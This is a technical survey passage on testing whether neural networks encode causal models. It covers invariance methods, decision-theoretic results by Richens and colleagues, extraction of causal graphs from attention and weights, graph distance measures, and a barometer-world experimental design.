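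When a barometer wears out, a network that forecasts storms from its reading makes errors, but one that forecasts them from the air pressure does not. If the only change were new paint on the barometer, both networks would still forecast correctly, so the test couldn't distinguish them. If low pressure itself starts to cause fewer storms, both make errors, so the test can't show which one had found the cause.

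### Invariant causal prediction

The method of Peters and colleagues searches for the direct causes of a target variable:

1. Collect data on the target and its possible causes in several environments.
2. For every subset of the possible causes, including the empty set, test whether it predicts the target in the same way in every environment. In a linear model, this means equal regression coefficients and equal error variance.
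3. Keep the variables that belong to every subset that passes.

The true set of direct causes should pass, and if it does, any variable that appears in every passing subset is a direct cause. If each test wrongly rejects a correct subset at most 5% of the time, there is at least a 95% probability that the variables shared by all passing subsets are all direct causes. This guarantee requires that no environment changes the target's mechanism and, in the basic version, that no hidden variable influences the target.

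The method may find nothing, as when the barometer wears out. The chance of a storm stays at 0.31, so the empty set passes and no variable belongs to every passing subset. This change shows that the reading alone is a bad predictor, but it doesn't identify pressure as the cause. The method can identify pressure with an environment in which low pressure is more common. Storms become more frequent there, so the empty set fails, and the reading alone fails too. Pressure passes with or without the reading, so the method returns pressure.

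With a single environment, a search for causes always returns the empty set, and adding environments can only increase the number of causes that the data identify. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (2018) similarly notes that causal variables give invariant predictions, but that inferring causes from invariance usually takes very many environments or extra assumptions.

Dividing one dataset at random doesn't create new environments, because both halves follow the same probabilities. Dividing it by an effect of the target can make a stable relation look unstable. If an experimenter sorts days by whether the streets flooded, storms will follow low pressure more often in one group than in the other, even though the weather works the same way in both. Peters and colleagues show that the guarantee still holds if the dividing variable is not an effect of the target, for example because it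 comes earlier in time.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Searching through subsets requires a list of variables, and a network that receives images has only pixels. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, train a network to find its own invariant features. In one of their examples, X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂:

X₁ = noise with variance σ²

Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²

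X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

In one training environment σ² is 10, and in the other it is 20. The best linear prediction of Y from both variables gives X₁ a weight of 1/(σ² + 1) and X₂ a weight of σ²/(σ² + 1). The weight on the effect, X₂, is 0.91 in one environment and 0.95 in the other. If someone sets X₂ to a million, this predictor gives a value over 900,000 for Y, although Y hasn't changed. A predictor that uses only X₁ is less accurate in training, but its weight is 1 in both environments and remains correct however X₂ is changed.

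Ordinary training on the pooled data would rely on X₂. Invariant causal prediction would also fail here, because the noise in Y varies between environments and even the correct set of causes doesn't pass. Arjovsky and colleagues require only that a single output layer on top of the learned features be the best one in every environment. In practice they minimise

Σ [Rᵉ + λ × (dRᵉ/dw)²]

where the sum runs over environments, Rᵉ is the error in environment e, and w is a number, fixed at 1, that multiplies the network's output. The derivative is zero if slightly enlarging or shrinking all the predictions would not reduce the error in that environment. The constant λ determines how heavily the training penalises features that would need a different output layer in each environment.

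"Invariant Risk Minimization" describes a test that uses images of handwritten digits coloured red or green. The label depends on whether the digit is at least 5, but it is flipped in 25% of cases, so a network that uses only shape can be right in at most 75% of cases. Colour agrees with the label in 80% of cases in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test. A network that uses only colour would therefore be right in 85% of training cases but only 10% of test cases. Reversing an association like this makes a much clearer test than weakening it.

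An experimenter can apply the same condition to a trained network by refitting its output layer in each environment. The small storm forecaster computes p, an estimate of the probability of low pressure. Its best output layer is 0.1 + 0.7p in the original world but 0.14 + 0.33p after the barometer wears out, so p doesn't meet the condition.

The forecaster fails here because its inference from reading to pressure is out of date, though its link between pressure and storms is still correct. After a low reading, p is still 0.794, but the correct value is now 0.27/0.62 = 0.435. With that value, the old output layer would give the right answer, 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.435 = 0.40. A network that receives only a reading can't detect that the barometer has worn out, so a fair test has to supply the pressure directly or give the network an input that indicates what has changed.

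### When invariance training fails

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analysed the method in a model with two kinds of features. Invariant features have the same relation to the label in every environment, while environmental features, such as colour in the digit experiment, have a relation to the label that varies. When the input is a linear mixture of these features and the network's feature extractor is also linear, the method finds the best invariant predictor if there are more training environments than environmental features. With an equal number or fewer, its solution relies on environmental features, and some predictor that uses only those features has a lower training error than the best invariant one.

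Arjovsky and colleagues noted that their theory requires many environments, although two were often enough in their experiments. Images may contain very many environmental features, so success with a few simulated variables is weak evidence that two environments will be enough for video.

If the mixture is nonlinear, a predictor can score almost perfectly on the training objective and behave nearly the same as the invariant predictor in the training environments. In environments that differ enough, it makes the same predictions as an ordinarily trained predictor on almost every input, and if the environmental features are reversed there, its accuracy is close to zero. Training may not find this predictor, but the proof that it exists is reason enough not to accept invariance across the training environments as evidence of a causal model. The test environments should therefore lie well outside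 the training range.

### Decisions under known interventions

A network that encodes interventional structure should be able to revise its predictions when the environment changes, as well as keep a prediction stable. For example, if we tell it that the barometer now gives false low readings half the time, it should lower its forecast after a low reading from 0.66 to 0.40. Richens and Everitt ask what follows if an agent can adapt in this way to a very wide range of changes.

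The agent may observe some of the environment's variables, is told which intervention has taken place, and then makes one decision. A utility function scores the decision based on what happens. Regret is the expected utility of the best possible decision rule minus that of the agent's rule. The family of interventions contains every local intervention and every mixture of them, where a mixture carries out each of several local interventions with a given probability.

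The two main assumptions are that the agent's decision doesn't influence any environment variable that affects the utility, and that no single decision rule is best whatever the environment's probabilities are. The analyst also has to know the utility function and the list of environment variables.

With these assumptions, Richens and Everitt prove three results:

- **Optimal agents.** If the agent always decides optimally, its decisions determine the causal graph and the joint probabilities of all the variables that influence the utility.
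- **Agents with small regret.** The decisions determine an approximate model, and for small regret the error in its probabilities grows in proportion to the regret. The recovered graph may omit weak links, but it contains no false ones.
- **The converse.** An approximate causal model is enough to find decisions with small regret under any of these interventions.

The results hold for almost all environments. An exception is an environment with a variable that affects only the spread of the utility, not its average, because no change to that variable would alter the best decision.

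The algorithm uses decisions made under interventions, so it isn't blocked by the causal hierarchy theorem, which rules out recovering a causal model from observations alone. It finds the mixtures of interventions at which the best decision changes. In an invented example, a boat owner can pay 0.2 to cover a boat, and a storm does damage worth 1 if the boat is uncovered. The owner sees neither the weather nor the barometer but knows what interventions may occur. With probability q, a machine sets the pressure to low, and a storm then occurs with probability 0.8. Otherwise the machine prevents the storm. The overall chance of a storm is 0.8q, so the owner should cover the boat once 0.8q exceeds 0.2, which happens at q = 0.25. An analyst who doesn't know the 0.8 can calculate it by dividing the cost of covering the boat, 0.2, by the value of q at which the best decision changes, 0.25.

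If an intervention sets the pressure to normal, the best decision is to leave the boat uncovered, so the analyst mixes that intervention with one that forces a storm. The same method works for the barometer's needle.

| Intervention with probability q | Otherwise | Decision flips at q | Recovered chance of a storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the pressure low | No storm | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Set the pressure to normal | Storm | 0.89 | 0.10 |
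| Force the needle low | No storm | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Force the needle high | No storm | 0.65 | 0.31 |

The flips show that pressure affects storms and the needle does not, but they don't show that pressure moves the needle, because the needle makes no difference to this owner. If the owner decided by looking at the barometer, the analyst could also recover the link from pressure to the needle. In the general proof, the analyst fixes every variable except one and checks which of the fixed variables affect it, starting with the direct causes of the utility and working backwards.

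Allowing for regret makes the switch point less certain. An owner whose regret may be as high as 0.04 could switch anywhere between q = 0.20 and q = 0.30, so the recovered probability could be anything from 0.67 to 1. If regret is limited to 0.01, the recovered probability would lie between 0.76 and 0.84.

Richens and Everitt tested the algorithm on 1,000 random environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables, one of which caused the other. They allowed the agent a regret of up to 30% of the difference in expected utility between its two decisions, measured before the intervention. The algorithm still found the right direction of causation in about 90% of environments, compared with 50% for guessing. They simulated the agent instead of training a network, computing the optimal decision in each case and choosing at random whenever both decisions were within the regret limit. The results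 therefore show that the algorithm tolerates imperfect decisions, but not that trained networks make decisions this good.

### How far the theorem reaches

Richens and Everitt conclude that any agent this robust must have learned a causal model, however it was trained. This result applies to every architecture, whereas an experiment on a particular network covers only that network. But the result is hard to use as a test, because it assumes the agent is robust to every mixture of local interventions on every relevant variable, including variables the agent can't observe. An experimenter can check only a finite sample of these mixtures. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that is robust to fewer interventions to have a less complete model, but the theorem doesn't specify how complete the model must be if the agent has passed, say, fifty tests.

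The condition on decisions excludes most robots and game-playing agents because their actions change the environment. Richens and Everitt say this condition mainly simplifies the proof. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan have since extended the result to sequences of decisions that affect the environment.

Richens and Everitt assume that the agent knows what has changed. This may also seem unrealistic, but they reply that it makes the agent's task easier. An agent that can adapt without a description of the change could also adapt with one, by ignoring it. So whatever an agent must know to adapt to known changes, it must also know to adapt to unknown ones.

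A more serious limitation is that the theorem does not establish how the agent stores its knowledge. The boat owner could memorise the four flip points without any concept of pressure. Under the theorem, this owner would still count as having the model, because an analyst who knows the costs can convert flip points into probabilities. In a network that worked this way, a readout might find no pressure variable, and there would be nothing to edit.

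The theorem also implies that if the training data fit two causal directions equally well, no training method can guarantee small regret under all these interventions. The decisions of a network with such small regret would reveal the causal direction, which the training data can't determine.

### Agents that pursue many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment fixed and varies the agent's goals instead. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can observe and reach all of them. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent's failure rate δ is the difference between the best possible chance of success and the agent's own, divided by the best possible chance.

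The decisions of such an agent determine the transition probabilities, which give the chance P of reaching each next state after each action. The error in the recovered probability is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5, the bound is 0.10 for an optimal agent that can handle 51 sub-goals and 0.05 for one that can handle 201. With 51 sub-goals, the bound is 0.14 for an agent that succeeds half as often as the optimal one.

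The analyst again looks for the point where the agent's choice changes. Suppose a lever lights a lamp with probability 0.7, and the agent has to pull it 50 times. Before starting, the agent must bet that the lamp will light either at most k times or more than k times. A good agent bets on more than k when k is small and switches to at most k when k reaches about 35. The analyst then estimates the probability as 35/50 = 0.7.

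The theorem does not extend to agents that are optimal only for goals about the very next state. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's choices give no useful bound on any transition probability. The agent needs to know at most which action is most likely to succeed, not its probability of success. The exact probability starts to affect the best choice when a goal involves repeated attempts.

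In another experiment, agents trained in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions each failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption of a limited failure rate. The average error in the recovered transition probabilities still fell as the agents learned to handle longer sequences, roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the sequence length. This is some evidence that good average performance is enough to recover these probabilities, at least in small environments.

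Transition probabilities don't always determine which variables cause which. Suppose the state consists of today's pressure and today's reading on a pressure gauge, and none of the agent's actions can move the gauge's needle independently of the pressure. The probability of each combination tomorrow is the same whether the pressure moves the needle or the needle moves the pressure. An agent can plan perfectly with its own actions and still be wrong about what happens if somebody else moves the needle by hand. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to changed environments requires more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one.

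Their method uses only the agent's decisions, and they warn that tests based on editing activations risk circular reasoning. They argue that assuming an agent will respond sensibly to an edited world state is already close to assuming that it has a causal model. This objection is fair if the experimenter takes the response for granted, but it has less force if the experimenter measures the response and compares it with a simulator, because the network could then fail the test.

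### Weaker assumptions about the agent

Several results relax the conditions of this theorem. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that choose partly at random and can't observe the whole state. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the limit on regret for every goal with a limit on average regret.

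Nayebi's proof treats predictions as bets. Suppose an agent can bet for or against an event, and the better bet wins with probability ½ + m. If the agent chooses the worse bet with probability w, its regret, as a fraction of the best possible chance of winning, is

w × 4m / (1 + 2m)

When the better bet wins 80% of the time, m is 0.3 and the regret is 0.75w, so an agent with a regret of 0.03 on such bets chooses wrongly only 4% of the time. Low regret on nearly even bets is weak evidence that the agent chooses correctly, because choosing wrongly adds almost no regret.

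Nayebi recovers an approximation of P(next state | state, do(action)) from bets about repeated transitions. The method also requires the recorded effect of choosing an action to be close to the effect of forcing it, and any difference between the two adds directly to the error. The result doesn't determine counterfactuals or causal relations between variables at the same moment.

If the agent can't observe the whole state, its choices on simple bets, even if perfect, show only whether an event is more likely than not. Offering the agent a choice between a bet on the event and lotteries with known odds reveals the probability its behaviour implies. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and no regret, the root-mean-square error of the recovered probabilities is at most 0.05.

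Nayebi also derives a condition on the agent's memory. Suppose two histories end in the same observation but require opposite, confident bets. An agent that stores them identically must get at least one of the bets wrong, so low regret requires its memory to distinguish them. The condition applies only to differences that the tasks test. A history table easily meets this condition because it can have a separate entry for every history, so we learn more from the result about what a memory must keep than about how it represents the environment.

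### Changes the network has already learned to handle

A network can pass a test in a changed environment because it learned a separate rule for that environment. Suppose the network receives the rate of false low readings as an extra input and trains on rates of 0.1 and 0.5. It could memorise the correct forecast after a low reading for each rate, 0.66 and 0.40, without learning why they differ. Testing at a rate of 0.3 would hardly expose this, because averaging the two memorised forecasts gives 0.53, close to the correct forecast of 0.49.

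At a rate of 0.9 the difference is much larger. The barometer then reads low equally often whatever the pressure, so the reading gives no information about the pressure and the correct forecast is 0.31. Extending the straight line through the two memorised forecasts gives 0.15. The experimenter should use the simulator before training to find cases where the two methods differ this much, and keep those cases out of the training data.

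A network can also pass by learning during the test. A transformer that has the last few hundred days in its input can count how often storms now follow low readings and forecast 0.40 without using any causal link. To prevent this, the experimenter can describe the change to the network, keep the weights fixed and score the first forecast, before the network has seen any outcomes from the new environment.

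Some researchers have instead used learning speed as evidence, since a model with the right causal structure should need to update only the mechanism that changed. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (2020) compares models of a cause and its effect and finds that the model with the right causal direction adapts much faster when the change is in the cause. Comparing speeds is therefore most useful when the experimenter knows which variable has changed.

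Learning from recent days isn't a fault in itself. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes an agent that uses a causal model to track both the current state and any change that may have occurred. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* studies agents that receive no description of their environment and have to infer it from experience, so any knowledge of it must be in their memory, where an experimenter can look for it. After the network has spent some weeks with the worn barometer, a readout might recover the new rate of false low readings from its activations. Editing the activations to set that rate back to 0.1 should raise the forecast after a low reading from 0.40 to 0.66 and leave the forecast for a day of known low pressure at 0.80.

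## Comparing a recovered graph with the true one

Edits, actions and changed environments each test a few causal links at a time. An experimenter who can extract a graph of all the causal links a network encodes can compare it with the simulator's graph. A match is evidence about the network only if the extracted graph came from the network, and not from the data or the extraction method.

### Ways to obtain a graph

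| Source | What counts as an arrow from A to B | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, the weights that set how much each input position draws on the others | B's position draws on A's | Each variable has its own position, and earlier layers have not mixed them |
| Network weights | The weights leading from input A to output B have a large product | The relation is roughly linear |
| Gradients | A small change in input A changes the forecast of B | Causes come earlier in time, and no hidden variable affects both A and B |
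| A trained decoder | A second network, trained on known graphs, outputs an arrow | The second network doesn't work out the graph from the data by itself |
| Edits | Changing the represented A changes the represented B | Each edit changes one variable and can reach the others |
| Decisions under shifts | The agent's choices change as they should if A affects B | The agent adapts almost optimally, and the analyst knows its utility function |

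A matrix of edit effects doesn't distinguish direct links from indirect ones. If A affects C only through B, an edit to A still changes C. To test for a direct arrow from A to C, the experimenter has to repeat the edit while holding B fixed.

### Two distances between graphs

In the barometer world, pressure causes both the reading and the storm. Suppose an experimenter recovers a graph in which the reading causes pressure and pressure causes the storm.

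Structural Hamming distance counts the pairs of variables whose connection differs between two graphs. A missing, extra or reversed arrow counts as one error. Here the distance is 1, because only the arrow between pressure and reading is wrong.

That small number hides a large error about interventions. Peters and Bühlmann (2013), in *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs*, proposed counting wrong effects instead of wrong arrows. For every ordered pair of variables, they use the recovered graph to calculate the effect of X on Y from ordinary observations. If the graph has an arrow from Y to X, forcing X leaves Y at its usual probability. Otherwise

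P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ P(Y | x, c) × P(c)

where the sum runs over the values c of X's direct causes in the recovered graph. A pair counts as an error if the result can be wrong for some probabilities that fit the true graph.

| Intervention | Outcome | True probability | From the recovered graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the pressure low | Low reading | 0.90 | 0.34 |
| Set the pressure low | Storm | 0.80 | 0.80 |
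| Force the reading low | Low pressure | 0.30 | 0.79 |
| Force the reading low | Storm | 0.31 | 0.66 |
| Bring about a storm | Low pressure | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Bring about a storm | Low reading | 0.34 | 0.34 |

Three of the six ordered pairs are wrong, so the structural intervention distance is 3.

This distance can also be too lenient. If the recovered graph is the true graph plus an arrow from reading to storm, the distance is 0, because in the observations the reading makes no difference to storms once the pressure is known. That is reasonable for a statistician who will estimate the strength of each arrow from data. But in a network, the extra link may already have a strength and produce a false effect. Peters and Bühlmann suggest also reporting the difference in the number of arrows. An experimenter testing a network should report the sizes of its predicted effects too, since a graph with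 the right arrows can still have the wrong strengths.

### Markov equivalence

The recovered graph fits the observations exactly as well as the true one. The probability of low pressure together with a low reading is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 in the true graph, which starts from pressure. In the recovered graph, which starts from the reading, it is 0.34 × 0.794 = 0.27. The two graphs also give equal probabilities for every other combination of pressure and reading.

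Graphs that imply the same independences among their variables are called Markov equivalent. Two graphs are equivalent if they link the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, where a collider is a common effect of two unlinked variables. The barometer world has three equivalent graphs: the true one, the recovered one, and one in which the storm causes pressure and pressure causes the reading. In all three, the reading and the storm are independent once the pressure is known. A graph in which the reading and the storm both cause pressure is not equivalent, because it would make them independent when the pressure is unknown. They are dependent in this world, since storms follow 66% of low readings and 13% of high ones.

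When a method can recover only the equivalence class, Peters and Bühlmann report the smallest and largest intervention distance within it. For the barometer, these are 0 and 3. They also tested the PC algorithm, which infers a graph from independence tests, on 100 simulated worlds with five variables and 100 samples each. A random graph was closer to the true graph than the algorithm's result in only 8 worlds by Hamming distance. By intervention distance, the random graph was closer than the worst graph in the algorithm's equivalence class in 77 worlds. The algorithm was much better at finding which variables are linked than at finding the directions of the links.

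If a network was trained only on observational data and the recovered arrows still point the right way, the experimenter has to explain where the directions came from. They may have come from the order of events in time, a restriction on the possible equations, or an accidental clue in the data.

### Graphs from attention

Training can make a simple transformer's attention weights encode a causal graph. In *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024) studied sequences in which each position has at most one direct cause among the earlier positions. They proved that training a simplified two-layer transformer makes the first layer's attention match the graph of these causes. Training strengthens attention between positions that carry much information about each other, and a direct cause carries more information about its effect than an indirect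 cause does.

This mechanism uses associations and takes their directions from the order of the input. Suppose every record in the barometer world lists the reading, then the pressure, then the storm. The reading is the best earlier source of information about the pressure, and the pressure is the best one about the storm. By the same reasoning, attention would encode the wrong graph from the example above.

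Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues (2025), in *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*, recovered graphs from larger transformers trained on human games of Othello and chess. The nodes are the moves of a single game, and each attention head in the last layer gives a separate graph:

1. Divide each row of the head's attention matrix by the weight that the move gives to itself. Treat the result as the total effect of each move on each later one in a linear model.
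2. Multiply this matrix by its transpose to get the covariances between moves.
3. For each pair of moves, test whether they are still correlated once other moves are held fixed. Remove the link if the correlation is not significant at the 0.01 level.
4. Orient the remaining links where the independences allow it, with no arrow from a later move to an earlier one.

For example, suppose the second of three moves gives attention 1/3 to the first and 2/3 to itself, while the third gives 1/7 to the first, 2/7 to the second and 4/7 to itself. After step 1, the first move has an effect of 0.5 on the second and 0.25 on the third, and the second has an effect of 0.5 on the third. Since 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, the path through the second move accounts for the whole effect of the first on the third. The first and third are therefore uncorrelated once the second is held fixed, so the method removes the link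 between them, even though the third move's attention to the first was 1/7.

The method assumes faithfulness, meaning that an independence reflects a missing link and not two effects that cancel. Rohekar, Gurwicz and Nisimov (2023) proved in *Causal Interpretation of Self-Attention in Pre-Trained Transformers* that an earlier version of the method recovers the right equivalence class, but their proof also assumes that a causal model generated each sequence. They expect errors wherever the network predicts badly.

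Rohekar and colleagues score a graph using the p-values from the independence tests. In a clear structure, the p-values of independent pairs should be spread out and those of dependent pairs should cluster near zero. The confidence score is the entropy of the p-values for independent pairs minus the entropy of those for dependent pairs.

The networks were trained on human games and tested on random legal ones. The Othello network's next move was legal in 95% of cases on average, but in only 88% after 15 moves. For inputs of 15 to 22 moves, confidence scores were significantly higher before legal moves than before illegal ones. With raw attention values alone, the difference was significant only at 20 moves. Switching off the lowest-scoring heads reduced accuracy less than switching off the highest-scoring ones. The independence tests therefore detect something in the attention that matters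 for legal play.

The results don't establish that the graphs are correct. The score measures how cleanly the tests separate links from non-links. Rohekar and colleagues compare graphs with the rules of the game only in illustrated examples. In one of them, a move turns over a disc, which makes a later move possible, and the graph contains the corresponding arrow.

An Othello move is an event in the environment, so an arrow between two moves can describe a real causal relation. But the network learned from human games, in which a player's plan may link two moves that the rules do not. The graph also has no node for the colour of a square, and it differs between games and between attention heads. It is best described as a graph of dependencies among moves, some of which may match the rules. Rohekar and colleagues place the associations in attention at the lowest level of Pearl's hierarchy.

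An experimenter could test a recovered graph with a game simulator by replacing one early move with another legal one, replaying the rest, and recording which later moves become illegal. The graph should contain a path from the replaced move to each move that became illegal.

### Graphs from a forecaster's weights

Lade, Jasti and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Bottlenecks Don't Discover Causal Structure (But Here's What They Actually Do)*, began with the opposite hope. They had trained Mamba, a network that carries a running state through a sequence, to forecast several variables at once. They multiplied its input weights by its output weights and took the absolute values:

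S = |W_out × W_in|

A large entry in row i and column j counted as an arrow from variable j to variable i. On simulated data, the method seemed to recover the graph reliably. Adding interventional data seemed to increase the method's advantage over Lasso (a form of linear regression that sets weak coefficients to zero) in all 12 configurations tested, with p below 0.00001.

They then added controls. The scores in the table are AUROC, the probability that a true arrow scores higher than an absent one, so 0.5 is chance.

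| Control | Result |
|---|---|
| Train a plain linear network of the same capacity | It matched or beat Mamba on all six simulated datasets. On one of them it scored 0.94 and Mamba 0.52. |
| Compare with carefully tuned linear regressions | The forecaster recovered the better graph in 6 of 48 cases and never made the better forecast. |
| Run established methods on Lorenz-96, a standard system with a known graph | The best method scored 0.99 and Mamba 0.72. |
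| Replace the interventional data with the same amount of extra observational data | Sample size explained about 60% of the apparent benefit of interventions. |
| Hold the variable at a constant instead of giving it a new random value at every step | The advantage over Lasso was significant in 3 of 12 configurations and averaged 0.002. |
| Give the same interventional data to Granger's method, which checks whether one variable's past improves the forecast of another | With 30 variables it gained 0.095. The forecaster's largest gain was 0.054. |

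Setting a variable to random values is a legitimate intervention and can be more informative than holding it constant. But Lade and colleagues have a simpler explanation for the remaining gain. While an experimenter forces a variable, its causes no longer determine its value, so records from that time are misleading examples for learning to predict it. These records badly hurt the results of lasso, which fits each variable separately, but affected the forecaster and Granger's method less.

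Three narrower findings remained. The forecaster beat the best regression by 0.121 on slightly nonlinear data, though only in one configuration. It improved by about 0.07 more than Lasso when given additional observations, and it was less affected by the misleading records. These findings do not amount to a method for discovering causes. An earlier round of the experiment had found the same effect after raising the number of training runs from 5 to 20, but the extra runs could not have shown that a control was missing.

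The negative result applies to one way of reading the weights, a method that ignores everything between the input and output layers. Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, instead measured how sensitive a transformer's forecasts were to each past value. In their simulations, this method recovered graphs about as well as established methods, or better. Raw attention was informative in one-layer transformers but revealed little in deep ones.

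They prove that these sensitivities identify the true graph under four assumptions: no hidden variable creates a false dependence, no effect occurs within a single time step, the input reaches far enough back to include every cause, and the data are faithful to the graph. The theorem applies to any model that fits the probabilities, so an observational model would also recover the true graph. When every cause is observed and precedes its effect, observing the causes' values gives the same forecast as setting them.

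The method fails if a common cause is hidden. In the barometer example, the small storm forecaster is sensitive to the reading, so its gradients would give a false arrow from reading to storm. Wang and colleagues found more false links as they hid more variables. Their procedure also keeps a fixed number of causes for each variable, so the experimenter partly decides how dense the graph will be.

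### Simulated data that reveal the causal order

Many benchmarks draw a random graph, give each arrow a random weight and add noise to every variable. An effect's variance then comes from both its causes and its own noise. For example, if A has variance 1 and B = 1.5A + noise with variance 1, then B has variance 1.5² + 1 = 3.25. Sorting the variables by variance could therefore recover the direction of the arrow without any causal reasoning.

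Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, measured this pattern as the fraction of directed paths that lead from a lower-variance variable to a higher-variance one. In their simulations of common linear benchmarks, it averaged more than 0.94. Their deliberately naive method, which sorts variables by variance and regresses each on the ones before it, matched two leading algorithms, NOTEARS and GOLEM. After they rescaled every variable to variance 1, the naive method did no better than a random order, and the algorithms that had done best on the raw data did much worse. On real measurements of proteins, the fraction was only 0.57, close to the chance level of 0.5.

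The clue also affects more recent work. In *Executing Causal Structure Learning with Linear-Attention Transformers* (2026), sorting and regressing still gives a lower Hamming distance than PC and another standard algorithm on raw simulated data.

Rescaling the variables doesn't remove every clue to the direction of the chain. If C = 1.5B + noise with variance 1, the correlation between A and B is 0.83 and the correlation between B and C is 0.94. Rescaling doesn't change these correlations, so someone could still guess that the chain runs toward the end with the stronger correlation. *A Scale-Invariant Sorting Criterion to Find a Causal Order* (2023) uses a related clue, the share of each variable's variance that the other variables explain.

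*Standardizing Structural Causal Models* (2024) proposes rescaling each variable during the simulation, before it influences the next. Herman, Wahl and colleagues (2025) report in *Unitless Unrestricted Markov-Consistent SCM Generation* that this removes the variance clue but reverses the trend in explained share in dense graphs. An experimenter should therefore run both sorting methods on the test data. If either recovers the true graph as well as the network does, the network's match is weak evidence that it encodes causes.

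### Extraction methods that supply the structure

A powerful decoder may do the causal discovery itself. *Does TabPFN Understand Causal Structures?* (2025) studies TabPFN, a network trained to make predictions from tables of simulated data. The researchers froze its weights and trained a decoder with 3.6 million weights to turn its activations into a graph. Training used 3.2 million datasets with their true graphs, and most of the datasets included marked interventions. On one of two measures, the decoder came close to a method designed for causal discovery.

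Replacing TabPFN's weights with random ones made the graphs worse, so its training contributed. But the design of the decoder mattered about as much. The score therefore measures TabPFN and the decoder together, and doesn't show that TabPFN had already computed the graph.

Researchers can also insert a graph into a network. *Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts* (Li, Al Jorf and colleagues, 2026) used a separately learned graph to bias TabPFN's attention. This raised TabPFN's AUROC under changed conditions by 0.011, while a random graph gave no gain. TabPFN can evidently use such a graph, and it probably wasn't already making full use of the same information.

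A second trained network is a stronger control than one with random weights. The experimenter could train one network in a world where pressure moves the needle and another in a world where the needle changes the pressure. The two worlds should produce identical observations but different results from interventions. The same extraction method should then recover an arrow from pressure to needle in the first network and the reverse arrow in the second. If it recovers the same graph from both, the directions came from the method or the observations.

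### Variables at the wrong grain

Comparing graphs also requires variables that someone could change separately. Lade and colleagues found that their climate data violated this requirement because it included both the El Niño sea temperature and an index of air pressure differences across the Pacific. They treat these as the same physical signal with opposite signs, but their first list of true arrows had one in each direction between them, so any method that detected the strong correlation got both arrows right. After they removed the two arrows, Granger's method fell from first to last of six methods, and Mamba rose from fourth to first. They don't trust the new ranking either, because only three true arrows remained.

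Variables that are too coarse cause a different problem. Suppose an experimenter merges pressure and reading into a single variable, "warning signs", which is present if either is low. Lowering the pressure produces a warning sign and makes the chance of a storm 0.80, while pushing the needle also produces one but leaves the chance at 0.31. The merged variable therefore has no single correct effect on storms, and the arrow between them has no single correct value. Before extracting a graph, the experimenter should check in the simulator that each variable can change while the others are held fixed, and that different ways of setting a variable to the same value have the same effects.

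## Combining the tests into one verdict

No single test rules out every rival explanation, so an experimenter needs a set of tests for which the explanations predict different results. The barometer world is small enough to show a complete design, using invented numbers.

### The extended world

The extended world has a weather front, a second barometer and an alarm:

- A front is present with probability 0.25.
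- Pressure is low with probability 0.9 if there is a front and 0.1 if not, which gives 0.3 overall, as before.
- Needles A and B each read low with probability 0.9 if pressure is low and 0.1 if it is normal. The alarm sounds whenever needle A is low.
- A storm follows normal pressure with probability 0.1. It follows low pressure with probability 0.9 if there is a front and 0.5 if not.

The front is a common cause of pressure and storms, and it is usually hidden from the network. Someone who sees low pressure can infer a front with probability 0.75, but forcing the pressure low leaves that probability at 0.25:

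P(storm | low pressure) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.80

P(storm | do(low pressure)) = 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.60

In the original world these two numbers were equal, so tests on pressure could not expose an observational model. Here they can.

Each training example is a log of one day's values, listed in random order so that the order gives no clue to causes. Each log omits some values, and a separate token marks each listed value as seen or forced. The front appears in one log in ten. On 2% of days, someone forces a needle or the front to a random value. Each log begins with needle A's rate of false low readings, which is 0.1 on some days and 0.5 on others. The figures below are for a rate of 0.1 unless otherwise noted.

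In training, nobody forces the pressure, and no log records one needle's reading when the other is forced. But the days with a forced front show that fronts change the pressure. The training data therefore determine the effect of forcing the pressure, as long as no other hidden factor affects both pressure and storms.

Mohammadpour and Franke held out a combination in a similar way. In one of their three contexts, they never trained the networks to predict the cause after both of its effects. The networks' errors on those cases were about ten times their overall error but far below those of a random baseline.

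The design also needs a twin world, in which the pressure influences the front instead. With suitable probabilities, the twin produces exactly the same observations as the first world. The two sets of training logs differ only on days when someone forces the front, because this changes the pressure in the first world but not in the twin. In the twin, forcing the pressure low also makes a front more likely, so the chance of a storm becomes 0.80.

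### The tests in order

1. **Calibrate the procedure.** Write small programs that behave like each explanation and check that the tests tell them apart, as Vakalis did with her artificial systems. Fix the thresholds now. A forecast within 0.05 of the correct value counts as right.
2. **Train the networks.** Train 30 in each world from different random starts. Check their errors on forced days separately, because a network that ignores the "forced" token loses little accuracy on average.
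3. **Fit the readouts.** Fit them for the pressure, the front and both needles, then score them on new logs against raw inputs, an untrained network and random labels.
4. **Run the matched interventions.** Force the pressure, and force needle A while showing needle B. Compare the forecasts and readouts with the simulator's values, including those that should stay the same.
5. **Shift the environment.** Set needle A's rate of false low readings to 0.9. Its reading then contains no information about the pressure.
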